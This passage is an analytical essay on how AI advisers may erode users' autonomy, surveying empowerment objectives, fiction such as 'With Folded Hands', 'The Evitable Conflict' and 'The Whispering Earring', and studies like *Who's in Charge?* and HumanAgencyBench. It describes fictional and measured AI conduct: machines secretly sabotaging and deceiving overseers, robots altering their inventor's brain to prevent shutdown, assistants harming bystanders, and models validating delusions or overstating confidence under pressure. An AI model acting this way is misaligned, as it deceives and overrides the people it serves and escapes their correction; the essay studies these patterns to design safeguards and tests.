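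Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen set of goals can distort the measure, particularly if it divides some goals more finely than others. One of their suggestions is to count every possible state of the world as a goal. The designer then doesn't have to list the goals, but the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world. If the model distinguishes 64 versions of a kitchen by their paint, the measure still gives paint extra weight.

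They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, and updating the weights as the AI learns. This would deal with the paint, but it would bring back part of the problem that the AI's ignorance of Joan's goals had solved. If the AI became 97% sure that she wanted the office, her ability to choose the dig would count for very little, even though she would need it most if the AI was wrong. A compromise would be to learn the weights from what people in general care about and never adjust them for Joan. She would then keep her choice of career because careers matter to most people, whatever the AI had concluded about her.

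### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers only its own user can disempower other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small simulated grids with movable boxes, where an assistant helped a user while a bystander was present. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, assistants trained to maximize the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, and those trained to infer the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%.

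The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, apparently because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. Other assistants did harm by failing to act. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did not help the user. Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where training on the user's empowerment alone had done harm, but the user reached fewer goals. Joan's adviser could do similar damage by reserving every interview slot in case she wants one.

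Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everybody from the start, which should prevent much of this, but there is very little evidence that it works. In a 2025 version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the other rooms. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, with tests promised for a companion paper. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that computing empowerment in larger worlds is becoming practical, but their agents were gathering resources and defending themselves, which would be especially worrying behavior in an AI that had confused its own empowerment with its user's.

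For now, empowerment seems more useful as a limit than as a goal. Heitzig and Potham also mention that an AI could help its user in any way that doesn't reduce people's power in the long run. Joan's assistant could then do her paperwork, as long as she didn't become less able to manage without it. The developer would still need separate rules for her decision rights, deception and the off switch.

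## Testing a design against stories of benevolent machines in charge

A developer who has written rules about decision rights, deception and the off switch can test them on fictional cases before anyone uses the system. Novelists have written many stories about benevolent systems that run people's lives. For each story, the developer can work out what is wrong with the arrangement and whether the rules would have allowed it. The problem is usually one or more of five conditions: force, deception, altered desires, lost capacity and the lack of a way out.

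### Tocqueville's guardians

The political model for many of these stories is a prediction in the second volume of Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* (1840). Tocqueville, a French political writer, feared that democracies would end up with guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined an "immense and tutelary power" that keeps people safe, supplies their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns. It seldom forces anyone to act, but its small, uniform rules constantly hold people back. It resembles a parent's authority, but it aims to keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood.

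People keep their comforts and their votes, and console themselves that they chose their guardians, but they lose the habit of deciding. Tocqueville thought that without this habit they would soon be unable to choose good guardians either. He even considered freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other. Obedience on a few important occasions affects few people, but daily obedience in minor matters gradually teaches everyone to give up their own will.

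That is awkward for a developer who protects Joan's large decisions and lets the assistant make the small ones. The developer can reply that Joan asked for help with her meals and can cook whenever she likes, whereas Tocqueville's rules bind everyone. This reply answers the complaint about obedience but not the complaint about practice, which McCord shares.

### Protection that nobody can refuse

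In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do the housework perfectly, but they also take over the driving, keep people away from kitchen knives and fit doors that only they can open. When their inventor tries to shut them down, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. The main character, Underhill, fears the same operation and quickly says that he is perfectly happy too.

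The townspeople keep their safety and comfort but lose the right to make nearly all decisions. They would report being very satisfied in a survey, because anyone who reported being dissatisfied would risk an operation.

Almost any rule against overriding people would exclude the humanoids, but such a rule wouldn't help Underhill's daughter, who gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. Nobody has forbidden her to play, and a gentler humanoid would discourage her just as much. Being outclassed doesn't always make people quit, though. People still play chess, although computers have been beating the best players for decades.

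Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, gives people far more freedom. A computer that must not let any human come to harm learns to control matter, then rebuilds the universe as a simulation where nobody ages and people can have almost anything they ask for. They keep their desires. They can even arrange to be killed, but the computer always brings them back. Caroline, who was old and dying when the computer took over, hates her new life and has no way to end it.

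The empowerment measure would not capture Caroline's complaint. If she could bring about a million different outcomes and the computer removed one, her empowerment would fall by about a millionth of a bit, whether the missing outcome was a shade of paint or the only exit. A developer therefore has to protect the exit with a separate rule.

The rule should also distinguish leaving the system from shutting it down. Caroline and the computer's creator eventually argue it into collapse, which ends everyone else's paradise. Her right to refuse the computer's protection doesn't obviously include a right to end it for people who want it.

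### Deception and altered desires

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the world's economy, and war and hunger have ended. Officially the Machines only give advice, but in effect they rule. When small errors appear, such as a canal falling behind schedule, the world's chief official suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their advice. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines expect disobedience and allow for it. She also concludes that they cause some of the errors themselves to reduce their opponents' influence, because they have calculated that humanity would suffer without the Machines. They don't explain this because the explanation might hurt people too.

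Managers keep their jobs and their right to reject advice, but rejecting it no longer has any effect. Suppose a manager always cuts the recommended output by 10%, and the Machine's target is 100 tonnes. It recommends 111, he cuts that to about 100, and he believes he has overruled it. Joan's adviser could similarly overpraise the office to offset her habit of discounting its advice. A rule that leaves the final choice to her wouldn't prevent this. An evaluator could test for it by asking the adviser to assess the same two jobs for two users, one who usually follows advice and one who usually resists it, and checking whether its assessment changes.

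Calvin isn't horrified, because she thinks humanity never controlled its future, which always depended on economic forces that nobody understood, and that the Machines at least mean well. Her argument is stronger than it first appears, since the Machines can't have taken away control that people never had. But people could study a recession and respond to it, whereas the Machines can anticipate people's response and cancel it out.

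The rulers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) are human, but their method would suit an AI that aims to satisfy preferences. They treat embryos chemically, condition infants and play lessons to sleeping children, so that each caste grows up wanting the life it will get. A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. People keep pleasure, health and company, and most get nearly everything they want, but they have lost the chance to form desires that the rulers didn't plan.

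Huxley's society even has an exit of sorts. The authorities send misfits to live together on islands, which one ruler calls a reward. Hardly anyone wants to go, because the authorities have shaped what people want. Joan would have the same problem if she let the adviser choose her desires.

Huxley's world includes much that most readers would reject for reasons other than its altered desires, such as a caste bred for drudgery. To judge altered desires on their own, a developer could imagine a society without castes, where conditioning only makes people calmer and kinder. That society is much harder to condemn, since parents try to make their children calmer and kinder too. The remaining objections are that people never learn who shaped their desires or why, and can't revise them afterwards.

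### Losing the ability to do without it

Vashti, in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), lives alone underground in a room with buttons for food, music, literature and baths. She knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one. Nobody has locked her in. When she first opens the wall to visit her son, the tunnel frightens her so much that she cancels the trip, though she makes it later. She still has her comforts and conversations, but she has lost the nerve and strength for anything else.

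The authorities meet little resistance when they close the exit by abolishing the respirators that people need to visit the surface. Forster explains that advanced thinkers like Vashti had always considered such visits foolish.

Then the Machine starts to fail. Vashti complains that her music is faulty, and a committee promises to forward the complaint in its turn. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) connects what follows with people's long habit of settling for "good enough". They get used to smelly bathwater and spoiled music. When the repair system breaks down, a lecturer proposes that everyone wait patiently until it recovers, and his audience applauds. Finally the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

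A developer could dismiss the ending by promising a backup machine, but the decline in complaints is harder to dismiss. A company that saw complaints fall might conclude that its service was improving when its users had only come to expect less. Somebody outside the system has to keep a standard that doesn't fall with the users' expectations.

### The favourable case

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, published from 1987 to 2012, describe the society that Yudkowsky complained about in *Amputation of Destiny*. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. People live for centuries with no money and hardly any laws. They can change their bodies, join a breakaway group, move to another civilisation or choose to die. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them around to make sure they don't kill again. The Minds could read people's thoughts but consider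 doing it without permission disgraceful, and they shun a ship that does.

So people keep the right to make their own decisions and to leave, even though the Minds know better. They lose most of their control over how the society runs, although they vote on some large questions, such as whether to go to war.

Even the Culture's Minds sometimes deceive people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a bored champion into travelling to an alien empire to compete in the game that determines its rulers. The Culture's covert branch has been using him all along to bring down the empire. A developer who permits deception in emergencies should decide beforehand who can authorise it and when the deceived person will find out.

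In the Culture, Banks imagines a consistent society that combines benevolent machines, great wealth and personal freedom. This doesn't show that anyone could build such a society, since Banks simply made the Minds that run it benevolent and gave people so much that they lose little by leaving.

### An adviser that is never wrong

The hardest case for rules against force and deception is "The Whispering Earring", which first appeared in Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). The magical earring first whispers to anyone who puts it on, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer refuses, it never repeats the suggestion and begins advising on major decisions. Its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. It serves no purpose of its own, so if a man would be happiest doing his job badly and going home to bed, it tells him to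 do that.

As the earring gets to know him, it starts telling him when to go to bed and what to eat for breakfast. Eventually it switches to a language of hisses and clicks, one for each muscle movement, which he learns to obey by reflex. Records of 274 wearers include nobody who regretted taking its advice, and most wearers end up rich and loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away. A sage wears the earring for two hours and questions it, then takes it off and has it locked in a vault.

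An assistant could pass the tests from the other stories and still do this to Joan. It wouldn't break a rule against overriding her, since she follows its advice willingly. It would have warned her, and she could stop using it. It might even score well on the measures of empowerment, if these were calculated on the assumption that it would never fail. The procedure for delegation would be more useful, because it requires Joan to renew the arrangement and sometimes decide for herself. The earring gives its warning only once, without reasons, and before the wearer knows what wearing it is like.

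It is less clear that the story sets autonomy against welfare. If the earring is never wrong, then its first piece of advice, to take it off, is right, and everyone who keeps it on would have been better off without it. Someone who cares only about welfare should therefore take it off too. According to the records, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it. As a reader pointed out in the discussion copied on frontpage, wearers should then also regret ignoring the first suggestion, yet they are supposed to live unusually happy lives.

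The earring's first warning may take the value of autonomy into account, but then its later advice should too. Someone who wants to solve a puzzle herself gains nothing from hearing the answer, so an adviser that took autonomy into account would often keep quiet, whereas the earring talks more and more.

A better test would leave out both the warning and the brain damage. One reader of Alexander's original post complained that the shrunken brain makes the earring too easy to refuse, and suggested "Consequence Glasses" instead. To the wearer, people who would make good partners look more beautiful, and people pitching bad career moves have annoying voices. A knob sets the strength of the effect. At a low setting, the glasses only protect the wearer from the tricks she is most vulnerable to. At a high setting, the appearance of nearly everything she sees reflects its consequences for her.

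Joan could wear the glasses and feel that every choice was her own, because the office would just look sunnier than the dig. She would keep her right to decide, her brain and control of the knob, but she would have trouble telling whether she liked the office itself or only how the glasses made it look. Low settings that correct a weakness she has named seem fine. At higher settings, the glasses resemble Enoch's cafeteria owner, whose customer leaves the bacon because of where he placed it.

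### Whether the earring is the wearer

In 2026 people on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued over what the wearer loses. A user called Dentosal had compared the earring to the temptation to let Claude manage one's life. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* replied that the wearer may have lost nothing important. If the neocortex has wasted away and the person still lives a coherent life, their memories, values and plans must be in the earring, the only place left. The essay therefore compares wearing it to moving a mind into better hardware.

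The essay draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity matters more than strict identity. It also uses a Greg Egan story in which a jewel inside the skull learns to copy the brain's activity until the brain is no longer needed. It treats the earring's first warning as something like informed consent, meant for people who would regard such a transfer as death.

Critics replied that Egan's jewel makes the choices its owner would have made, while the earring makes better ones. One said that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. In the job example, a perfect copy of Joan would pick the worse job 40 times in a hundred. An adviser that is right 90 times, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, picks the same job as Joan only 58 times. The adviser may contain an excellent model of her, but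 in the other 42 cases it doesn't choose the job that model would choose.

The essay's writer, who has ADHD, replies that stimulants also lead to better choices without replacing the person who takes them. This is a good reply, since Joan at fifty will probably choose better than she does now and will still be Joan. So the critics go too far if they claim that a better chooser with your goals can never be you.

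But the writer also reports endorsing the effects of the stimulants when not taking them. A long-term wearer of the earring can't make that check, because by then nobody is left who could take it off and decide whether to put it back on. The wearer also gets no reasons for the earring's advice. In a comment on the essay, another reader contrasted the earring with a wise teacher, whose advice a student has to interpret, apply and sometimes reject. People who improve in that way can explain why they now choose differently.

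The earring can give Joan a happy life without thinking as she does, which further weakens the claim that a perfect model of someone's goals is in effect that person. It only needs to know what would please her and what her family expects. Similarly, a scientist can predict what an ant will do without the ant living on inside the scientist. A critic on LessWrong also pointed out that the earring has reason to keep acting like the wearer only as long as that makes the wearer happiest.

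The essay answers that nothing in the story shows anyone's values changing. That is true, but Alexander hardly describes the wearers' personalities. The 274 wearers presumably began with more varied ambitions, so it is a little suspicious that so many end up as rich pillars of the community.

When an early reader said it didn't matter who was living such a good life, Alexander asked whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived much the same life, only better. Some of the example's force comes from disgust at worms. Replacing the brain gradually with something cleaner would make the offer more tempting without changing who ends up in charge.

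A developer doesn't have to settle whether Joan survives as the same person. If she doesn't, the earring has provided a good life for something else, and even a welfarist should object. If she does, she still can't question what the earring has her do. The essay argues that people already leave their muscle movements to unconscious processes, but those processes don't choose people's jobs. The essay also accepts that current language models are neither perfectly aligned nor reliably honest, so both sides have reason to be careful about delegating much to them.

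### How far to trust a story

One consistent story is enough to show that one thing is possible without another. *Brave New World* shows that a society could satisfy people's desires without letting them govern themselves, whether or not its science is plausible. But even many such stories would not tell us how likely that society is. Plots about contented people are dull, so writers have a reason to imagine disasters whether or not disasters are probable.

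Authors also choose the endings. Williamson later said he had settled the theme in his notes before writing, that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. He traced the story's emotional force to his overprotected childhood. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted offering his rebel only an insane utopia or a primitive village, and said he would now add a third choice. Forster's Machine breaks down, and Alexander's earring shrinks the brain. The essay's writer calls that shrinkage unrealistic, since even decades in a coma wouldn't do that much damage. A reader may condemn the system for one of these harms and mistake that for an objection to losing autonomy.

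An author's explanation doesn't settle what a story can be used to test. In a follow-up post quoted on frontpage, Alexander explained that the parable was about the danger of becoming too powerful yourself, not about relying on outside technology. A reader replied that someone who made perfect decisions with their own brain would be exercising it rather than losing it. That seems right, so the story is more useful as a test of advisers than of personal power.

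The best protection is to remove the extra harm from the story and ask whether anything is still wrong. A reader who would accept Forster's Machine if it ran forever was worried about reliability. But if the reader would still dislike Vashti's fear of the tunnel, a backup machine wouldn't meet that objection.

*The Diamond Earrings*, a variation on Alexander's story, is more useful than most because it tests the lack of a way out almost in isolation. The wearer gives one command, and for a year the earring makes his body carry it out, even if he screams for rest. He chose the aim himself, nobody deceived him, and the earring does exactly what he asked. When the year ends, the athletes are lean and the scholars learned, but they collapse and weep. The story gives a reason to let people cancel even the commitments they most wanted to keep.

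A developer can also turn the stories into tests for a model, but should disguise them, since the model was probably trained on the originals and may recognize the expected answer. The humanoids could become a home-care assistant deciding whether to lock an old man's oven after he has told it not to. The developer should then change one detail at a time, such as whether the man understands the risk, and see whether the assistant's behavior changes when it should.

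| Condition | Clearest cases | Question for a real design |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Williamson's humanoids | Can the system act for a competent person, or block her, after she has refused? |
| Deception | Asimov's Machines | Does its advice change when it expects the user to resist? |
| Altered desires | Huxley's rulers | Does it score better when users come to want what is easier to provide? |
| Lost capacity | Tocqueville, Forster, Alexander | What could users still do for themselves if it stopped tomorrow? |
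| No way out | Williams's computer, *The Diamond Earrings* | Can a user leave at a bearable cost, without the system's agreement? |

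## Measuring whether users still make their own decisions

Developers can use disguised stories to test an assistant before its release, but these tests can't show how years of use affect people. To learn that, developers can study users' conversations, log what users and the assistant do, test what users can do without it, and ask them later about their decisions.

These sources track different parts of autonomy. Logs of the adviser's actions are the best evidence about decision rights, because they record whether it ever accepted a job without Joan's approval. We can observe her capacity for self-direction only when she decides something alone. Questionnaires measure how autonomous users feel, and users may score high even when the adviser is steering them. Later regret is some evidence that a decision didn't fit Joan's values, although she can regret only what she has noticed. Conversations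 contain hints about all these parts, such as whether she asks for reasons or just for a verdict, but they usually end before she acts.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* was the first large study of such conversations. Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

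Anthropic calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from the formal measure of empowerment that researchers use in training. In Anthropic's example, someone is deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might distort her beliefs by misleading her about her suitability for other work. It might distort her value judgments by getting her to weigh titles and pay above the creative work she cares about more. And it might distort her actions by drafting a cover letter that she sends unchanged, even though it stresses qualifications she doubts and omits her real motives.

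The researchers found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. If a large chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume, the severe cases come to roughly 76,000, 48,000 and 17,000 a day. Some conversations may count in more than one category, so adding these figures could overstate the total.

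The rate per person could be very different. If severe belief distortion occurred at random across conversations, someone who has three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have a 57% chance of at least one case a year. It almost certainly doesn't occur at random, but the study examined each conversation separately, so nobody can tell from it whether 76,000 cases would involve 76,000 people or a much smaller group who had repeated cases.

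Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. The rate for education and career was also under 1%, but that category made up 38% of all conversations, and much of it was probably coursework and CVs. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that advice on which job to take is low-risk.

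In the typical severe case, the user asked for what Claude provided. People who suspected that strangers were following them asked whether they were crazy, and Claude answered "CONFIRMED". Others asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted its verdict that their partner was toxic. Some had it write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. A few treated it as an authority over them, calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions. Severe cases of treating Claude as an authority were rare, at about 1 in 3,900 conversations, but conversations where users did this more also had more potential for distortion.

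### What users reward

*Who's in Charge?* examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a distorted value judgment or action had occurred, since those signs often included regret. It stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false, because a user who still believes it sees no reason to complain.

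These ratings matter because developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. To test whether such a model discourages disempowering answers, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to select the top-ranked response from increasingly large sets. If the model discouraged disempowering answers, their share of the selected responses should have fallen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

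So the preference model was less biased toward these answers than the raw ratings suggest, but it gave Claude little incentive to avoid them. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the grader was noisy. When two answers gave identical advice, it sometimes passed only the one that added something like "but you know best". A developer who trained a model against this grader might get an adviser that adds the phrase but otherwise behaves the same.

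Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common in the conversations users rated, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether users had changed, grown more willing to confide in Claude, or started rating different conversations.

### What these rates leave out

The study mostly measures the potential for harm, which doesn't always lead to actual harm. For example, a user who asks Claude for a verdict on her boyfriend may ignore it. Clear signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because people who regret sending a message seldom return to tell the chatbot.

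Rare events are also hard to count accurately. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe belief distortion, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the measured rate. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on severe cases. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

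The categories are also an imperfect measure of autonomy. A user who hands over many decisions across her life counts as a severe case, even if she reviews the arrangement every year and can end it. But the Joan who took an instant verdict on every job, flat and doctor for ten years might never produce a severe conversation, since each one would contain a single ordinary question.

Small changes in what researchers ask can also change the answer. Anthropic let outside groups each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and found that a badly worded question could cause conversations to be sorted into misleading categories. A Stanford lab in this program found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and also that they delegated consequential tasks in over half. Both can be true because a person can decide what she wants from a legal letter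 and then have Claude write it. But reported separately, the two figures would give very different impressions of who is in charge.

### Testing the assistant

Testing the assistant is easier than testing its users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors, with 500 simulated requests per behavior. In the test closest to Joan's case, a user asks the model to make an important life decision, gives reasons such as stress, and says they will act on the answer. Another model scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for every fault.

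The average score on this test was 39%. Anthropic's models averaged 60%, Google's 43%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Scores could also vary widely within one company, as OpenAI's o3 scored 49% and its GPT-4.1 under 4%. Models typically expressed some hesitation, then recommended a course of action anyway.

I doubt that this is always a fault. If Joan asks which job is better and the adviser has good evidence, a clear recommendation doesn't take away her right to decide. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that nobody should rely on current models for such decisions after a single message. That is reasonable for a chatbot that knows nothing else about the user, but less so for an adviser with years of context and a good record. They also warn developers against using the scores as a target.

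Another of their tests may be more useful for evaluating a job adviser. The user has an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, like money. The model loses points if it steers the user toward the conventional option. Anthropic's models scored lowest on this test, at 25%, although they were the best at leaving decisions to the user. An adviser could therefore tell Joan the choice is hers while nudging her away from the dig, and a score that combined the two tests would not reveal this.

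*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in conversations of up to six turns with a simulated user who kept pushing. On criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench, the models showed the desired behavior 73% of the time but avoided the undesired behavior only 46% of the time. Because the conversations were longer and the scoring was different, these figures can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

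One of the conversations is very close to Joan's. A user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and a better one far from family. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted overstating its certainty. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count the instruction as taking over the decision. The more serious fault, which a single-message test would have missed, seems to be that the model expressed more confidence when the user lost patience, although its evidence hadn't changed.

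### Whether people notice bad advice

Tests of the assistant can't show how people respond to it. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports on experiments in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The researchers use "cognitive surrender" to mean letting the AI do one's thinking. People also seem less willing to admit ignorance when the AI's advice is wrong and money depends on their being right, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

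In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser over time. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The AI was always right in some groups and always wrong in others.

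When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the persuasive technique most associated with success.

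Joan's situation is closer to the version without feedback, because she learns how one job turned out but never how the other would have. She knows far more about her own life than the participants knew about physics, which should help her spot bad advice. But the result undermines the common reassurance that users will notice if an adviser goes wrong, since they need some way to find out.

People are more cautious about letting an AI act for them than about asking it for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of 121 people, participants refused every available AI adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked an adviser that argued from their own values for the option those values seemed to oppose, so they weren't simply looking for agreement. The choices were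 hypothetical, but they give developers a reason to count how often users consult an AI separately from how often they delegate to it.

### Skill without the AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the harm. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

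The difference between the two versions suggests that the effect on skill depends a good deal on how the AI helps. But findings from school mathematics may not apply well to choosing a job, which people practise much less and are not tested on.

*Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on that judgment. It gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but can still go where they want.

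Whether losing a skill harms Joan's autonomy depends partly on whether somebody else could do the task for her. Forgetting how to format a CV doesn't harm it. If she can no longer read an employment contract, she depends on whoever reads it for her, but she can get a second opinion from a lawyer or a rival adviser. Her autonomy suffers if the only reader available is the adviser she needs to check. If she can no longer work out what she wants from a job, a second opinion can't fully replace that ability, because she would have no standard of her own for choosing between the opinions.

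### A monitoring plan for the job adviser

A developer could combine these methods as follows.

| What to record | How to record it | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on the user's behalf | Log every message the adviser sends and the approval for it | Any action without permission or after a refusal |
| Unaided judgment | Twice a year, give users practice job offers to compare without the adviser | Scores fall further than in a comparison group |
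| Response to bad advice | Include some wrong recommendations in other practice cases, with users' prior consent | Users accept wrong recommendations nearly as often as right ones |
| Independent attempts | Note how often users give their own view before asking | A steady fall, or distress when the adviser is unavailable |
| Later regret | Interview users after six and twelve months, including those who left | Users increasingly say they wouldn't decide that way again |
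| The adviser's behavior | Run the same simulated users on every new version | It gives in to pressure or steers unusual values more than before |

The signs of dependence in the fourth row come from *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which also lists repeated delegation of decisions that the user could reasonably make. None of these signs is strong evidence alone. Joan may stop giving her own view because she is busy, and a user who rarely overrules the adviser may have a very good adviser. The plan therefore includes planted errors. If Joan accepts nine in ten right recommendations but only two in ten wrong ones, she is still checking the advice, whereas accepting nine in ten of both would mean she isn't.

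The practice cases need right answers, which real job choices lack. A developer can base those answers on aims the user has already stated. If Joan wants her evenings free for her children, one of the two practice contracts could mention night shifts on its third page. The test would then measure whether she can find what matters to her, without anyone else deciding what should matter to her.

The developer also needs a comparison group, because people's skills can change for reasons unrelated to the adviser. Few users would agree to go without any AI for years, so the developer could randomly assign them to two versions of the adviser, one that opens with its verdict and one that first asks for theirs. If one group ended up choosing correctly 60% of the time without the adviser and the other 55%, the developer would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting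 the difference. That assumes one practice question per person, and asking several would reduce the number of people needed. Everyone should also take the test before they start using the adviser, since both versions might weaken people's judgment and a comparison between the two groups could miss that.

Following people for a year is more intrusive than counting anonymous conversations, so users should be able to decline. Someone outside the company should run the interviews and choose the planted errors. The developer should set the warning levels before seeing any results, because a five-point fall is easy to explain away afterward.

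Most companies already collect user approval. Low approval is a useful warning, but high approval isn't good evidence that users still govern their own lives, because Claude's users gave better ratings to the riskier conversations and people in the UK trial followed advice that left them no better off. Users also give their approval too early to judge the effects of the advice. Joan gives her thumbs up just after the adviser has relieved her of a hard decision, months before she knows what the job is like and years before she might need to choose one without the adviser.
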